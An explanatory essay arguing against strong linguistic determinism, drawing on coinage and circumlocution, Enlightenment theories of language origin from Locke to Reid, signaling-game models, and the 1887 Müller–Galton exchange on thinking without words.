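# Why Strong Linguistic Determinism Fails: The Argument from Language Origins and Circumlocution

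## What strong linguistic determinism says, and the argument against it

Strong linguistic determinism is the view that a person's language fixes the limits of what that person can think. Many writers call it the strong Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, although both men sometimes wrote more cautiously than the label suggests. Linguistic relativity is the weaker view that differences between languages influence how their speakers think. Speakers can notice such an influence and correct for it, but they could not think past a limit fixed by their language.

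Most linguists reject the strong view, usually in part because people must have had ideas before there were words for them. Speakers also still coin words and describe things they cannot name, so thought cannot be limited to what a language already has words for. The anthropologist John Lucy has complained that linguists who open with this kind of argument attack a straw man, since researchers now study much weaker hypotheses. In the textbook chapter *My language limits my thoughts*, Kaplan grants that Lucy may be right about linguists but finds the strong view common elsewhere, for instance in the belief that a people with no word for a thing has no concept of it.

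The argument is easy to state and harder to aim, because strong linguistic determinism can mean several things.

### Four claims about language and thought

The *vocabulary claim* is that a person can think only what some word in their language already names. German has the word *Schadenfreude* for pleasure in another's misfortune. If the vocabulary claim is true, English speakers could not have had the idea until they borrowed the word. Deutscher (2010), in *Does Your Language Shape How You Think?*, asks whether people who have never heard the word really find the idea hard to understand. The claim is much stronger if "their language" means only the words a person knows, rather than every word in a large dictionary. For example, English has the word *philtrum* for the groove between the nose and the upper lip, but Kaplan notes that few non-specialists know it, and they still know the groove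 is there.

The *sentence claim* is that a person can think only what some sentence of their language can express, whether or not a single word names it. Suppose a woman recognises a friend at the far end of a street by his walk, but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. If the sentence claim is true, either some sentence can express what she recognises, or her recognition is not a thought.

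The *no-language claim* is that there is no thought without language. Babies recognise their parents' faces before they know any words, and if the claim is true, they are not thinking when they do so. Many philosophers have defended it. According to Carruthers in *The cognitive functions of language*, Donald Davidson argued that nobody can interpret a creature as having a finely specified thought unless it has linguistic behaviour, and that creatures without such behaviour therefore have no such thoughts. Carruthers rejects this inference because he takes thoughts to be real states of a mind, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

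The *acquisition claim* is that people need words to first form some concepts, though they may later use those concepts without words. People don't discover electrons through everyday observation, so they learn about them from teachers and books. Carruthers thinks it obvious that a person without language could not acquire concepts such as electron, neutrino and DNA.

Linguistic relativity is a much weaker claim than strong determinism. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson compared the English sentence "I hired a worker" with its Russian counterparts. A Russian speaker has to choose a verb form that shows whether the hiring is complete and a noun that shows whether the worker is a man or a woman. Jakobson expected speakers to pay attention to whatever their grammar requires them to express. English speakers can still mention the worker's sex or ask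 about it, but their grammar doesn't require them to.

### How the claims come apart

A sentence can mention anything a word names, so anyone who accepts the vocabulary claim has to accept the sentence claim too. But the sentence claim does not imply the vocabulary claim. Kaplan points out that everyday English has names for the big toe and the little toe but none for the three between them. English speakers can still say "the toe next to my big toe", so a person who could think exactly what English sentences can express could think about that toe even though it has no name.

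The no-language claim could be true while both of these are false. A creature might need some language before it can think at all, but then be able to think much that its language cannot express. The no-language claim could also be false while the sentence claim is true of everyone who speaks. Infants might think without language, then lose that way of thinking once they learn to think in sentences.

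The acquisition claim concerns how people first come by a concept. Carruthers distinguishes the part language plays in a developing mind from any part it plays when an adult thinks. One can consistently believe that babies think, that adults often think of things they have no word for, and that nobody would have arrived at the concept of a neutrino without being able to talk to other people. Number is a harder case. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact quantities. According to *The Pirahã and the cognitive gap in Frege's theorem* (2026), exact number depends on some practice with tokens, which can be number words, tallies or knots. On that account, the Pirahã lack a tool, but their language does not prevent them from acquiring it.

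How much the sentence claim would limit what people can think depends on how much a language can express. The philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed that any language can express any proposition, a hypothesis known as effability. If he was right, the sentence claim could be true without keeping speakers of one language from thinking any proposition that speakers of another can think. A determinist who believes that some languages make some thoughts unthinkable therefore has to reject effability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* points out. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024) treats effability as a hypothesis that a single counterexample would refute and that nobody has yet refuted. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, finds that the counterexamples linguists have proposed seriously undermine Katz's exact wording, and leaves open whether a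 slightly weaker principle survives.

*If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025) starts from the premise that whatever one language can express, all can. The usual defence of this premise, known as effability, is that when a language lacks a distinction in one part of its system, its speakers draw on another part. For example, Turkish has verb endings that mark whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it. English has no such endings, but its speakers can say "apparently" to show that they only heard about the event.

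Languages also grow, so the sentence claim has to concern a language as it stands at a given time, with the words and grammar it then has. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, imagines that Alice is thinking of exactly one fact. Anyone can then stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence whose content is that fact. Pruss finds it plausible that this works for anything a human being can think, and concludes that human thought sometimes exceeds the language people actually have but never the language they could have. Similarly, under the philosopher John Searle's Principle of Expressibility, which Fraissler examines in a dissertation, people can say whatever they can think. None of this helps the determinist, because in these cases people extend the language to fit the thought. If "their language" included every possible extension, the sentence claim would be true, but not because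 language limits thought.

### From a description to a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) recorded pairs of students as one told the other, who was behind a screen, how to arrange twelve black paper figures. Each figure was an angular silhouette, and English has no word for any of the shapes. When a language has no single word for an idea, it has a *lexical gap*.

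One student compared a figure to "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". This is a *circumlocution*, a description in several words that expresses an idea for which no single word is available or known. The pairs went through the same twelve figures six times. On the second round the description was "the person ice skating that has two arms", and from the fourth round on it was "the ice skater". These two people now used those words to mean a particular piece of black paper, though to anybody else they would still have meant someone on skates. This is a small case of *coinage*, which means making a new word or giving an old one a new meaning.

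Speakers also use circumlocutions when their language has a word but they can't remember it, so not every circumlocution reflects a lexical gap. Pruss distinguishes new terms that people can introduce entirely in their existing language, as mathematicians explain "continuous" using "limit", from those that require something outside language, such as pointing at the thing. The ice skater is a mixed case because the student described the figure in plain English, but the partner could also check the description against all twelve figures on the table.

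### The argument in numbered steps

The strand from origins begins with the fact that vocabularies have a history:

1. Every word was once new. Before somebody introduced it, the language had no such word.
2. A person who gives a new word its meaning must already have in mind what the word is to mean.
3. So people have had in mind things that no word in their language yet named.
4. If language fixed the limits of thought, they could not have done so. Therefore it does not fix them.

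The strand from circumlocution begins with ordinary talk:

5. Speakers daily convey, by describing them, ideas for which they have no word.
6. A person who sets out to describe an idea must have the idea in mind, without a word for it.
7. So speakers daily think of things for which they have no word.
8. If language fixed the limits of thought, they could not do so. Therefore it does not fix them.

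Hardly anybody would dispute step 1. Even a borrowed word was first coined by someone. English speakers took *Schadenfreude* from German, but some German speaker was the first to put it together. The argument depends mainly on step 2. Kaplan's examples are the telephone and the computer, which people invented and named although nobody in the 1500s had a word for either. The *Whorfianism* entry adds that thinking about concepts nobody has named yet is part of a scientist's job. A determinist has to dispute this step, perhaps by holding that the coiner always gets the idea and the word together.

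Kaplan applies the same reasoning to learning. To explain "logarithm", a teacher has to describe the concept. But if pupils cannot grasp a concept until they have a word for it, they will not understand the description, and much of formal education should fail.

Anyone can check steps 5 and 6 against a day's conversation, whereas the coining of most words went unrecorded. Kaplan mentions an English speaker who needs to pick out a certain blue and calls it "the color of that guy's shirt". Some familiar examples are weaker than they look. When a word is on the tip of the tongue, the speaker plainly has the concept and can't recall the word, but the language still has it. This is evidence against the view that the word must be present in the mind at the time, but not against the vocabulary claim, as long as "their language" means the language of the whole community.

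### "Thought is language" and "language determines thought"

The two strands also bear differently on different accounts of how language might limit thought. In *Linguistic relativity*, a review of the research, Wolff and Holmes (2010) distinguish two such accounts. On the view that thought is language, the units of thinking are the words of the thinker's language, such as English or Russian. On the view that language determines thought, the mind has concepts distinct from words, but language shapes the basic categories so strongly that it can overwrite distinctions a person could draw before. They compare this with the way infants stop noticing differences between speech sounds that their native language does not use.

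Wolff and Holmes reject both the view that thought is language and the view that language determines thought, and they use the coinage argument against the first. If people thought entirely in words, nobody could coin words for new concepts, because "there would be no way of imagining their meanings". They infer that people think in some other medium, which they call conceptual representations or mentalese. Against the second view, they rely mainly on evidence that speakers whose languages group things differently by name still tend to judge how similar those things are in much the same way. They had good reason to use different evidence, because someone who thinks that language determines thought can accept that the coiner had a wordless idea and add that the idea fell within categories the coiner's language had already laid down.

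Kaplan introduces the strong hypothesis as the view that people cannot think about "things that can't be expressed in my native language", but argues against it with things for which a language has no word, such as an unfamiliar haircut. A language can lack a word for something and still be able to express it. The student with the paper figure had no word for it but described it in thirteen existing words of ordinary English. Since a circumlocution itself consists of words, it is unclear which of the four claims it refutes.

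## 1690 to 1772: could speech have been invented without thought?

The first people to speak could not have used circumlocutions, because they had no words to build them from. If they had ideas before they spoke, they had them without any language. Their case therefore bears on the sentence claim and the no-language claim as well as the vocabulary claim. Eighteenth-century philosophers who argued about the origin of language were also arguing, often openly, about whether people can think without it. They had no evidence of how speech began, so they reasoned from what they believed speaking and thinking require.

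### Locke: ideas first, then words

The English philosopher John Locke gave the argument from origins its simplest form in *Of Words*, the third book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He held that each person's thoughts are hidden from others, so people needed signs that others could perceive. Sounds suited the purpose, and speakers attached them to ideas by choice. If nature had made the connection, Locke argued, everyone would speak the same language. He concluded that a speaker cannot use words meaningfully without ideas for them to mark, because they would then be "the signs of he knows not what".

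Locke gives the example of a child who has noticed only the shining yellow color of gold, and who therefore calls the yellow in a peacock's tail gold too. Someone who has also noticed gold's weight uses the word for a yellow, heavy substance. For Locke, what people have noticed limits what their words can mean, which is the reverse of determinism.

Locke admitted that people learn many words before they have the ideas, and that some adults go on using such words as a parrot would. He treated this as a fault in their speech. But most people also learn words such as "electron" before they have the idea, so Locke's principle is more plausible for the person who coins a word than for the people who learn it.

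Locke also asked where people got words for things they cannot see or touch. "Spirit" first meant breath and "angel" first meant a messenger, and he thought that "imagine", "comprehend" and "conceive" also came from words for physical things. He supposed that speakers who wanted to describe the workings of their own minds had nothing to show their listeners, so they borrowed familiar words to help them form the idea. If he was right, these speakers had noticed something in themselves before they had a word for it.

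The history of the words does not settle whether he was right. The word for spirit would have the same history whether somebody noticed something within himself and then chose the word for breath to describe it, or people formed the idea of a spirit only as they came to talk about breath in new ways.

### Rousseau's puzzle

Aristotle taught that names have meaning only by convention. Anyone who says that people chose their words has to explain how they settled on the same ones. According to Lifschitz, in *The Enlightenment revival of the Epicurean history of language and civilisation*, the ancient followers of Epicurus asked how people could have agreed on what words meant if they had no language to agree in. The Roman poet Lucretius also thought it foolish to suppose that one man had given out names to everybody else, because he could not have known what words were good for before anyone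 had used them.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau turned this into a puzzle about thought in *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of The Inequality of Mankind* (1755). He imagined people before society, wandering alone and hardly ever meeting the same person twice, and could not see why they would need to speak. A child might make up words to ask its mother for things, but every child would make up different ones and would soon wander off.

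He then supposed that they did need to speak, and found a worse difficulty. If people need speech to learn to think, they must have needed thought even more to invent speech. They also could not easily have agreed to use sounds as signs, since "speech seems to have been highly necessary to establish the use of it".

The puzzle comes from assuming both that people cannot think without speech and that they invented speech by thinking. The modern argument against determinism keeps the second assumption and rejects the first. Ebbels argued this way in 1887, during the dispute over the philologist Max Müller's view that there is no thought without words. Rousseau, by contrast, stated the puzzle with an "if" and argued in the same pages that the first assumption is partly true.

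Rousseau thought that animals have ideas because they have senses, so he did not hold that all thought requires language. But he believed that nobody can form a general idea, such as the idea of a tree as opposed to this particular oak, without words. Anyone who tries to picture a tree in general will picture one that is tall or short, bare or leafy. He said that when a monkey goes from one nut to the next, the sight of the second merely brings back the taste of the first, and the monkey does not compare them both with a general idea of nuts.

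The first speakers, who could name only ideas they already had, would therefore have given each oak its own name. Rousseau admitted he had "no conception" of how they got from there to a word for all oaks. He thought it could almost be proved that humans could not have created languages unaided, and he left it to others to decide whether language or society had to come first. Deaf people have since created new sign languages, so people can create a language unaided, at least if they already live together.

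Rousseau's argument about general ideas works only if people have nothing to think with except images and words. He is right that a mental picture of a tree is always a picture of some particular tree. But the word "tree" is also a particular sound, and it is general only because people apply it to every tree. A monkey that treats every nut as food also responds to nuts in a general way. Rousseau would need to explain why applying one sound to many things amounts to having a general idea when treating them all alike does not.

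### Condillac, Süssmilch and Herder

The French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac had already offered a way round the difficulty in his *Essay on the Origin of Human Knowledge* (1746). He imagined a boy and a girl lost in the desert some time after the biblical Flood, before they had learned any signs. As Aarsleff (2001) translates him in *The origin and progress of language*, each child could perceive, pay attention, remember and, to a very limited extent, imagine while they lived apart. Each child connected a need with whatever had relieved it.

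Once the children lived together, one of them would cry out and reach for something, and the other would see this and help. After this happened many times, they learned to connect each cry with a want. Then they began deliberately making the cries they had first made by instinct, and much later they added spoken words.

On Condillac's account, thought and speech could develop together. A little attention makes a first sign possible, and the sign then makes attention easier to direct. Rousseau objected that Condillac had assumed a kind of society among the inventors of language, which Rousseau doubted. The objection is weak if meant to apply to real people, because human infants die unless somebody looks after them.

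It is harder to explain how a child goes from crying out in need to crying out to bring the other child. A child who cries out for that purpose must already expect the cry to bring the other. So some thought, perhaps very modest, still comes before the first deliberate sign.

Johann Peter Süssmilch, a German theologian, kept the first assumption behind Rousseau's puzzle, that people cannot reason without language, and gave up the second, that they invented it. He argued that they would have needed reason to invent language, so God must have given it to them. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *Language and Enlightenment*, he presented this argument in 1756 and published it in 1766, in reply to Pierre Louis Moreau de Maupertuis, the president of the Berlin Academy.

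Johann Gottfried Herder answered Süssmilch in *Treatise on the Origin of Language*, which won the Academy's prize in 1771, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and was published the next year. Herder argued that people could not have understood God's words unless they already had reason and therefore, by Süssmilch's own principle, already had language. Parents use words to draw a child's attention to differences between things, but the child still has to notice them, whereas a parrot learns only the sounds.

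Herder's reply works if God taught language as parents teach it, but not if God created people who could already think and speak, which is how Condillac described Adam and Eve. Even then, people would have had to coin later words themselves. Lifschitz quotes the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that God taught Adam to name the creatures in front of him and that Adam added more names as he needed them. The argument from origins can begin with any of those later names.

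Herder's second objection in the essay, now in his *Philosophical Writings* (2002), has lasted better. He objects that Süssmilch had shown at most that people do not attend, reflect or abstract properly or easily without signs, which does not mean that they cannot do so at all. An argument for strong linguistic determinism must likewise show that some kind of thinking is impossible without words, because evidence that words make it easier supports only linguistic relativity.

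Herder thought that reason and language began together. He imagined a lamb walking past. A hungry wolf sees food and a ram sees a mate, but a person who wants neither can notice that the lamb is white, soft and woolly. Then it bleats, and the sound stands out. When the lamb comes back, the person thinks, "Aha! You are the bleating one!"

Herder called the remembered bleat a "word of the soul". A person need not say it aloud, and he thought a solitary savage or a man who had been mute all his life would have such words too. If the first act of reflection already includes a word, the inventors of language did not need to reason before they had words. He added that Rousseau had unwittingly conceded this, because Rousseau's natural man learns by copying animals, and someone who notices that wolves howl, that he does not, and that he could is already reflecting.

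Herder avoids the puzzle by using "language" so broadly that a private mark nobody else knows about counts as a word. On that definition it is easy to say that nobody thinks without words, but the claim is then irrelevant to whether English or Russian limits what its speakers can think. His observer recognises the lamb before anyone has a name for it, so the claim that vocabulary limits thought is false on Herder's own account. His inner words are closer to mentalese than to any spoken language.

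It is also doubtful that the bleat is a word. Herder argued that a person can tell two things apart only by a third thing, a distinguishing mark, and that this mark is an inner word. But a wolf can tell a sheep from a rock. Herder answered that instinct drives the wolf, whereas people are free to direct their attention. That may be a real difference, but it does not make the feature a person attends to a word.

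Süssmilch had asked whether children who grew up among bears had language. Herder replied that their reason lay buried, and that after returning to human company they learned to speak, as no bear could. Their learning to speak is good evidence that they had a capacity for language. But Herder had just ridiculed people who fall back on a mere "ability" for reason, and had insisted that human beings always have reason itself.

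### Reid: natural signs before artificial ones

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid was more interested in how people agree than in how they think. Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), set out to correct the common opinion that people are by nature as speechless as animals, and that they contrived signs and then fixed their meanings by consent. He distinguished *artificial signs*, which mean only what their users have agreed they mean, from *natural signs*, which everyone understands without any agreement. His argument runs as follows:

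1. Artificial signs get their meaning from an agreement among the people who use them.
2. So people made some agreement before they had any artificial signs.
3. People cannot make an agreement without signs.
4. So people used signs before they had any artificial ones.
5. Signs that do not depend on an agreement are natural signs.
6. So people had natural signs before they invented artificial ones.

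Reid's natural signs are tones of voice, gestures and facial expressions. He thought that two strangers with no common language could use them to ask, refuse, threaten, trade and even promise. Animals also have natural signs but, as far as Reid knew, no notion of a promise. He believed that people without that notion could never have invented language, however clever they were. So he credited the first speakers with an idea of agreement before they had a word for it. That is a separate claim about human nature, which none of the six steps proves.

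What the steps show about thought depends on whether natural signs are a language. According to Alexander (2010), in *Reid's Theory of Language*, Rom Harré and Daniel Robinson hold that they are not, and that Reid meant them as a non-linguistic foundation for words. Alexander disagrees. He holds that having meanings is enough to make natural signs a language, and that Reid's view was close to that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an innate inner language. If Alexander is right, Reid's first speakers had a language before they had any words, so Reid's argument does not threaten the no-language claim.

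Alexander also defends step 3. He reasons that an agreement made without signs would have to be artificial, so it would depend on artificial language, which depends on agreements. This argument uses "artificial" in two ways. People can make knives and baskets without talking, and an agreement might be man-made in the same sense.

Turri (2013), in *Reid on the priority of natural language*, disputes the first two steps. A man called Wally might decide to use the word "wolves" for wolves without agreeing on it with anyone. If this counts as an agreement with himself, he made it without signs, so step 3 would be false.

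Perhaps Reid meant only signs that other people understand. Turri then imagines that Wally meets a stranger who happens to have made the same decision. She understands him, although they never agreed on anything. But this is a lucky accident, and she has no good reason to interpret him as she does. So Turri describes Howie, who has just escaped a pack of wolves and sees a stranger about to enter the forest. Howie howls "owooo" to warn her. Everyone in the area knows what a wolf sounds like, so he can expect her to understand, and she does.

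A defender of Reid has replied that Reid was concerned with communication, and that a word coined in private does nothing for it. The defender also counts Howie's howl as a natural sign, because wolves howl, and adds that Howie's appearance and behavior help guide the stranger.

But people have to learn that howling means wolves, as they learn that smoke means fire. Powell explains in *Thomas Reid on Signs and Language* that Reid thought people learn some signs by experience and understand others because of how nature has made them. Reid's natural language consists of the second kind. If learned signs are enough for step 4, his argument no longer shows that people were born with a language.

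Turri admits that his cases are peculiar. He still accepts Reid's conclusion as the best explanation of how people who share no words can quickly build a common vocabulary, which happens all the time. For example, one of them points at several apples, saying "apple" each time, and the others understand because pointing already means something to them.

### Signals without an agreement

The American philosopher David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) that shared signs need not depend on agreement or luck. He defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that people keep to because they expect others to keep to it and because each does better by doing the same. Agreement can create those expectations, but so can precedent. Lewis's people still have to reason about what others will do, whereas later theorists replaced them with learners who merely tend to repeat whatever has worked.

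Suppose wolves come each night from the north or the south, equally often. A lookout can see which way they come. A shepherd in the valley cannot, but he can guard either the north gate or the south gate. The lookout can clap or whistle, and neither sound means anything yet. If the shepherd guards the right gate, both men benefit.

Two boxes represent the lookout's habits, one for each direction. Each box starts with one ball marked "clap" and one marked "whistle". The shepherd has a box for each sound, with one ball for each gate. Every night the lookout draws a ball from the box for the direction he sees, and the shepherd draws from the box for the sound he hears. They act on what they draw and put the balls back. If the shepherd guarded the right gate, each man adds another ball like the one he drew, and otherwise the boxes stay the same.

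On the first night they have a 1/2 chance of success, because the shepherd is equally likely to pick either gate. Suppose the wolves come from the north, the lookout claps and the shepherd guards the north gate. The lookout's north box now has two "clap" balls and one "whistle" ball, and the shepherd's clap box has two "north" balls and one "south" ball. If the wolves come from the north again, the chance of success is

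(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61%.

But if they come from the south, the new habit is a hindrance, because a clap now tends to send the shepherd to the wrong gate. The chance is then

(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or about 42%.

The average is 37/72, or about 51%, so the first success hardly helps. Suppose their next success comes when the lookout whistles for the south. Every box then favours the same code by two to one, and the chance of success from either direction is 5/9, or about 56%. At nine to one, it would be 82%.

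Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that in this game, with two equally frequent states, the learners reach a perfect code with probability one. Chance determines which code they reach. A clap is as likely to end up meaning south as north, so it is not a natural sign.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved that with more states, this kind of learning can settle permanently on an imperfect code. Suppose wolves also come from the east, and the men have a third gate and a third signal, a shout. The lookout might end up clapping or whistling for the north and shouting for both the south and the east. The shepherd would guard the right gate on only two nights out of three.

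Learning can also fail when one state is much more common than the others. If the wolves come from the north on nine nights out of ten, a shepherd who ignores the lookout and always guards the north gate will be right nine times out of ten. Simon Huttegger proved in 2007 that populations can get stuck this way when successful behaviour spreads by imitation.

So Reid's first step is not true of all signs. He could save it by counting any shared habit as an agreement, but then step 3 would be false, because the lookout and the shepherd need no earlier signs to form their habit.

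The lookout has two boxes because he can tell north from south before any sound stands for either. Without that ability he would have only one box, his signals would carry no information, and the shepherd would be right no more than half the time. This counts against the vocabulary claim if telling the two directions apart is a kind of thought. Rousseau would probably have ranked it with the monkey and its nuts, and a machine with two sensors could do the lookout's job. The model does not test the acquisition claim, because the lookout never learns to draw a distinction that he could not draw at the start.

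A determinist can also use the model to answer the argument from origins, which assumes that whoever coins a word already has its meaning in mind. In the wolf game, the clap acquires its meaning through trial and reward, and neither man has to intend this or even notice it. The determinist could therefore accept that the first signals arose from habit, and claim that thought began only when people had enough of them. This would solve Rousseau's puzzle by giving up his second assumption, that people invented speech by thinking. The reply is much less plausible for words that people coined on purpose, such as "telephone".

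## 1887: Max Müller, Galton and the dispute over thought without words

Rousseau concluded that if people needed speech to think, they could not have invented it. In 1887 Friedrich Max Müller, a German-born scholar of Sanskrit at Oxford, asserted that they do need it. He published a long book, *The Science of Thought*, and explained its main ideas to a general audience in London. He believed that language and reason were the same thing, and wrote in *Three Introductory Lectures on the Science of Thought*, "No reason without language, no language without reason."

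Greek had one word, *logos*, for thought and word as a single thing, but English had none, so Müller made do with the compounds "thought-word" and "word-thought". He had an idea, found no English word for it and made one up, which fits the argument against determinism. He could have answered that he already held the idea through the Greek word.

### Thinking as addition and subtraction

Müller followed Hobbes in defining thinking as adding and subtracting. Judging that a whale is a mammal adds whales to the mammals, and judging that a whale is not a fish subtracts them from the fish. Müller's definition left out sensations, emotions, memories and mental pictures, all of which he readily credited to animals. But he could not allow that animals think, "if we define thinking by speaking".

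Much of his case rests on this definition. If thinking means sorting things into general classes, and nobody can form a general class without a sign for it, then nobody thinks without signs. Müller also used "word" broadly, so that three raised fingers, a shaken fist and an Egyptian hieroglyph all counted. A deaf person who uses sign language is therefore not a counterexample. Neither is somebody who solves a problem without signs, because Müller would not call that thinking. The one substantial question the definition leaves open is whether people can form a general concept without a sign.

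Müller argued that people cannot think without words in his Gifford lecture *Language and Thought*, published in 1889. Snow, milk, chalk and linen have the same colour, but he claimed that nobody can single that colour out without a word such as "white". He also asked his listeners what they were thinking of. Anyone thinking of a dog would have to answer "dog", or its equivalent in another language, even silently. This shows that people need words to report a thought, but not that they needed words to have it.

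His other evidence came from the history of words. Philologists had traced the vocabulary of Sanskrit to about 800 roots, and Müller found that these expressed only 121 concepts, mostly actions such as digging, plaiting and striking. He held that every thought anyone has ever had derives from these concepts. By his account, a single root meaning "to tether" produced the Latin words for cattle, money and peace, a Greek word for frost and a German word for prison.

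Müller thought that ideas such as spirit had grown out of older words. Locke had instead taken the old meaning of "spirit", breath, as a sign that people had borrowed the word for something they had already noticed. Yet Müller himself described "spirit" as a name by which people "tried to lay hold of the perceiver". If they were trying to get hold of something, they already had it in mind, as Locke believed.

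The root for tethering raises another difficulty for Müller. If words led people to their ideas, it is odd that the same root led the Romans to money and the Greeks to frost. Something besides the root must have guided them. Müller could say that the rest of their language did, but somebody still had to see that making peace is like tying two parties together before using the old root for peace.

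### Galton's examples

Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics who had surveyed how people form mental pictures, replied in *Nature* on 12 May 1887. He wrote that one proven case of a person thinking without words would disprove the whole theory, and he offered himself as that case. Müller agreed that one proven case would be enough.

When a mechanism did not fit, Galton would examine it, pick out the right tools and repair it, often without thinking of a single word. At billiards he followed the probable course of the ball with his eye before he played the stroke. He thought words would be useless in fencing, because forming a word in his mind took him as long as saying it.

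He also described adding up the strokes a clock makes in twelve hours. He wrote the numbers from 1 to 12 in a row, with the same numbers in reverse beneath them. Each of the twelve columns adds up to 13, so the two rows total 13 × 12, and one row is half of that, or 13 × 6 = 78. He said he did this without any mental words.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. Müller replied that fencing is not thinking, and that a snake also strikes without thinking. Doing the sum is plainly thinking, but Galton wrote down numerals, which count as signs in Müller's sense. The repair is a better example, since Galton had to work out what was wrong and which tool would fix it. Müller answered that beavers and bees also build without words, and that Galton had the words "tool", "defect" and "fit" in reserve even if he did not pronounce them.

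Galton's trouble with writing is harder to dismiss. He often reached results that were perfectly clear to him and then had to "translate" them into a language that did not fit them well, which would have been unnecessary if his thoughts had consisted of English words. When the right word came, it usually followed the thought.

Galton also used nonsense words as temporary symbols, much as a mathematician uses *x* and *y*. This partly supports Müller, because Galton evidently found it useful to have some sign. But a thinker who can make up a sign whenever he needs one is not confined to the words of his language.

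Galton accused Müller of assuming that everybody's mind was like his own. He concluded from his inquiries that a fairly small number of people habitually think without words. But he and his correspondents were reporting on their own minds, and nobody else could check whether they had used words without noticing.

The Duke of Argyll, a politician who also wrote on science, sided with Galton in the same month. He thought language was necessary for the progress of thought but not for the act of thinking. Müller later remarked that this might concede everything he had argued for. It does so only if Müller's claim was about how thought develops rather than what thought is.

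### The people with no word for a shop

In his reply of 15 May, Müller pointed to Galton's remark that he had to inhibit mental words, and argued that nobody can inhibit a word that is not there. Three days later Galton answered with a new example. He had been wondering whether pulling down a tobacconist's shop would make room for a new street. When he pictured the shop, he also seemed to smell it, and he suppressed the smell because it had nothing to do with the question. He said that words often came to him in the same way, by association.

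This is a good reply, because nobody would infer from the smell that Galton was thinking in smells, and a word coming to mind likewise does not show that he was thinking in words. He also pointed out that removing the shop from the row of houses was a subtraction. Galton had certainly reasoned about what would follow if the shop were gone, though Müller could object that by subtraction he meant taking things out of a class, not out of a street.

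Müller replied on 19 May that some peoples have had no name or concept of a shop. If they saw this one, they would call it a house, a cave, a hole, or "at all events a thing". Without even the word "thing", he wrote, thought would disappear altogether. He argued similarly in the Gifford lecture that somebody who had never heard of an elephant would still call it an animal or a quadruped. He argued that even "What do you call it?" was a name.

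The determinist's best answer to circumlocution is that a person who lacks the right word still has other words, so somebody groping for a description has not shown that they are thinking without language. But a determinist who gives this answer concedes several points.

First, Müller gives up the vocabulary claim by allowing that these visitors might call the shop "a chamber of smells and horrors", a circumlocution he based on Galton's letter. This leaves him with the sentence claim.

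The answer also weakens the link between word and thought. Suppose the visitors call both the tobacconist's and the baker's next door a "thing". They can still tell the two apart and prefer to have one pulled down. The word is the same, so the difference in what they have in mind comes from something else. Müller would say it comes from what they see, which he did not count as thought. But then the word "thing" barely limits what they can think about.

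The answer also does not explain how people find better words. A visitor who tries "cave" and rejects it in favour of "house" must be comparing both words with something. Müller thought people grope for words when they do not quite know what they are naming. An officer who knows the ranks will say "lieutenant-general" at once, and somebody who does not will say "that man". This is often true, but Galton was describing thoughts he already found clear.

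Müller mainly defended the claim that thought is impossible without language. He did not believe that poor languages confined some peoples more than others. He told his London audience that the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego had a dictionary of 32,430 words, more than twice as many as Shakespeare used. His reply about the shop also implies that speakers of any language can think about almost anything.

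### Building a concept and using it

Müller also argued that nobody could play chess without words, because each piece moves according to its "name and concept". Karl Pearson, Galton's biographer, objected in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that a player can link the moves to the shape of the piece, and that Müller had obscured the matter by adding "and concept". The English bishop is a fool in French and a runner in German, but it moves the same way whichever name a player uses.

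The biologist George Romanes, who studied animal minds, wrote in June that Müller was confusing the claim that nobody could have invented dominoes without names for numbers with the claim that nobody could play dominoes without names. Romanes accepted the first claim but denied the second. He mentioned a performing dog that could play dominoes, according to a colleague who had satisfied himself that its owner was not signalling to it.

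Romanes compared words to scaffolding, which builders need to put up a house but not to keep it standing. He also pointed out that people who suddenly lose their words through aphasia, a language disorder that brain damage can cause, may keep their reason. The acquisition claim comes from this argument, although Romanes went further and considered it settled that there could never have been *any* concepts without names.

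Müller replied in July that he had never meant that people must silently rehearse their words. The word "therefore" can stand for pages of argument, and nobody goes through them all again. He described thinking as working with "half-vanished words", which people can have only if they once had whole ones. This amounts to accepting that words are a scaffolding for thought. If words can vanish while thinking continues, then thinking and speaking are not the same thing, however much thinking depends on speech. Yet his second contribution to *Nature* after this reply, published in March 1888, was titled *Language = Reason*.

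### Ebbels's objection and Müller's answer

In June 1887 Arthur Ebbels, another correspondent, argued that if people could not think without language, and could not have language without thinking, they "would never have had either, except by a miracle". This was Rousseau's puzzle, and Ebbels used it as a reason to reject Müller's theory. He thought it more likely that people had gradually put vague thoughts into words, and that thought and language had then improved each other.

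The objection also applies to Romanes. If no concepts can exist before names, the first person to name anything had no concept to name. The objection does not apply to the acquisition claim, which concerns only some concepts. People could have named digging first and gradually progressed to numbers.

Müller did answer Ebbels, in the same letter of July 1887. He wrote that Ebbels had plainly not read *The Science of Thought*, which explained the origin of language without any miracle. The explanation came largely from the German philosopher Ludwig Noiré, who thought that language began with the sounds people make when they work together. As Noiré, in *My Own Theory on the Origin of Language*, described it, the same sound recurs whenever a group does the same work, until the sound alone can bring the work to mind. Müller divided the process into five stages, which run as follows for digging:

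1. People are conscious of their own repeated acts of digging.
2. They utter a sound as they dig.
3. They become aware that the sound goes with the digging.
4. They repeat the sound in order to recall the digging.
5. They add other elements to the sound, so that "dig-here" comes to mean a hole.

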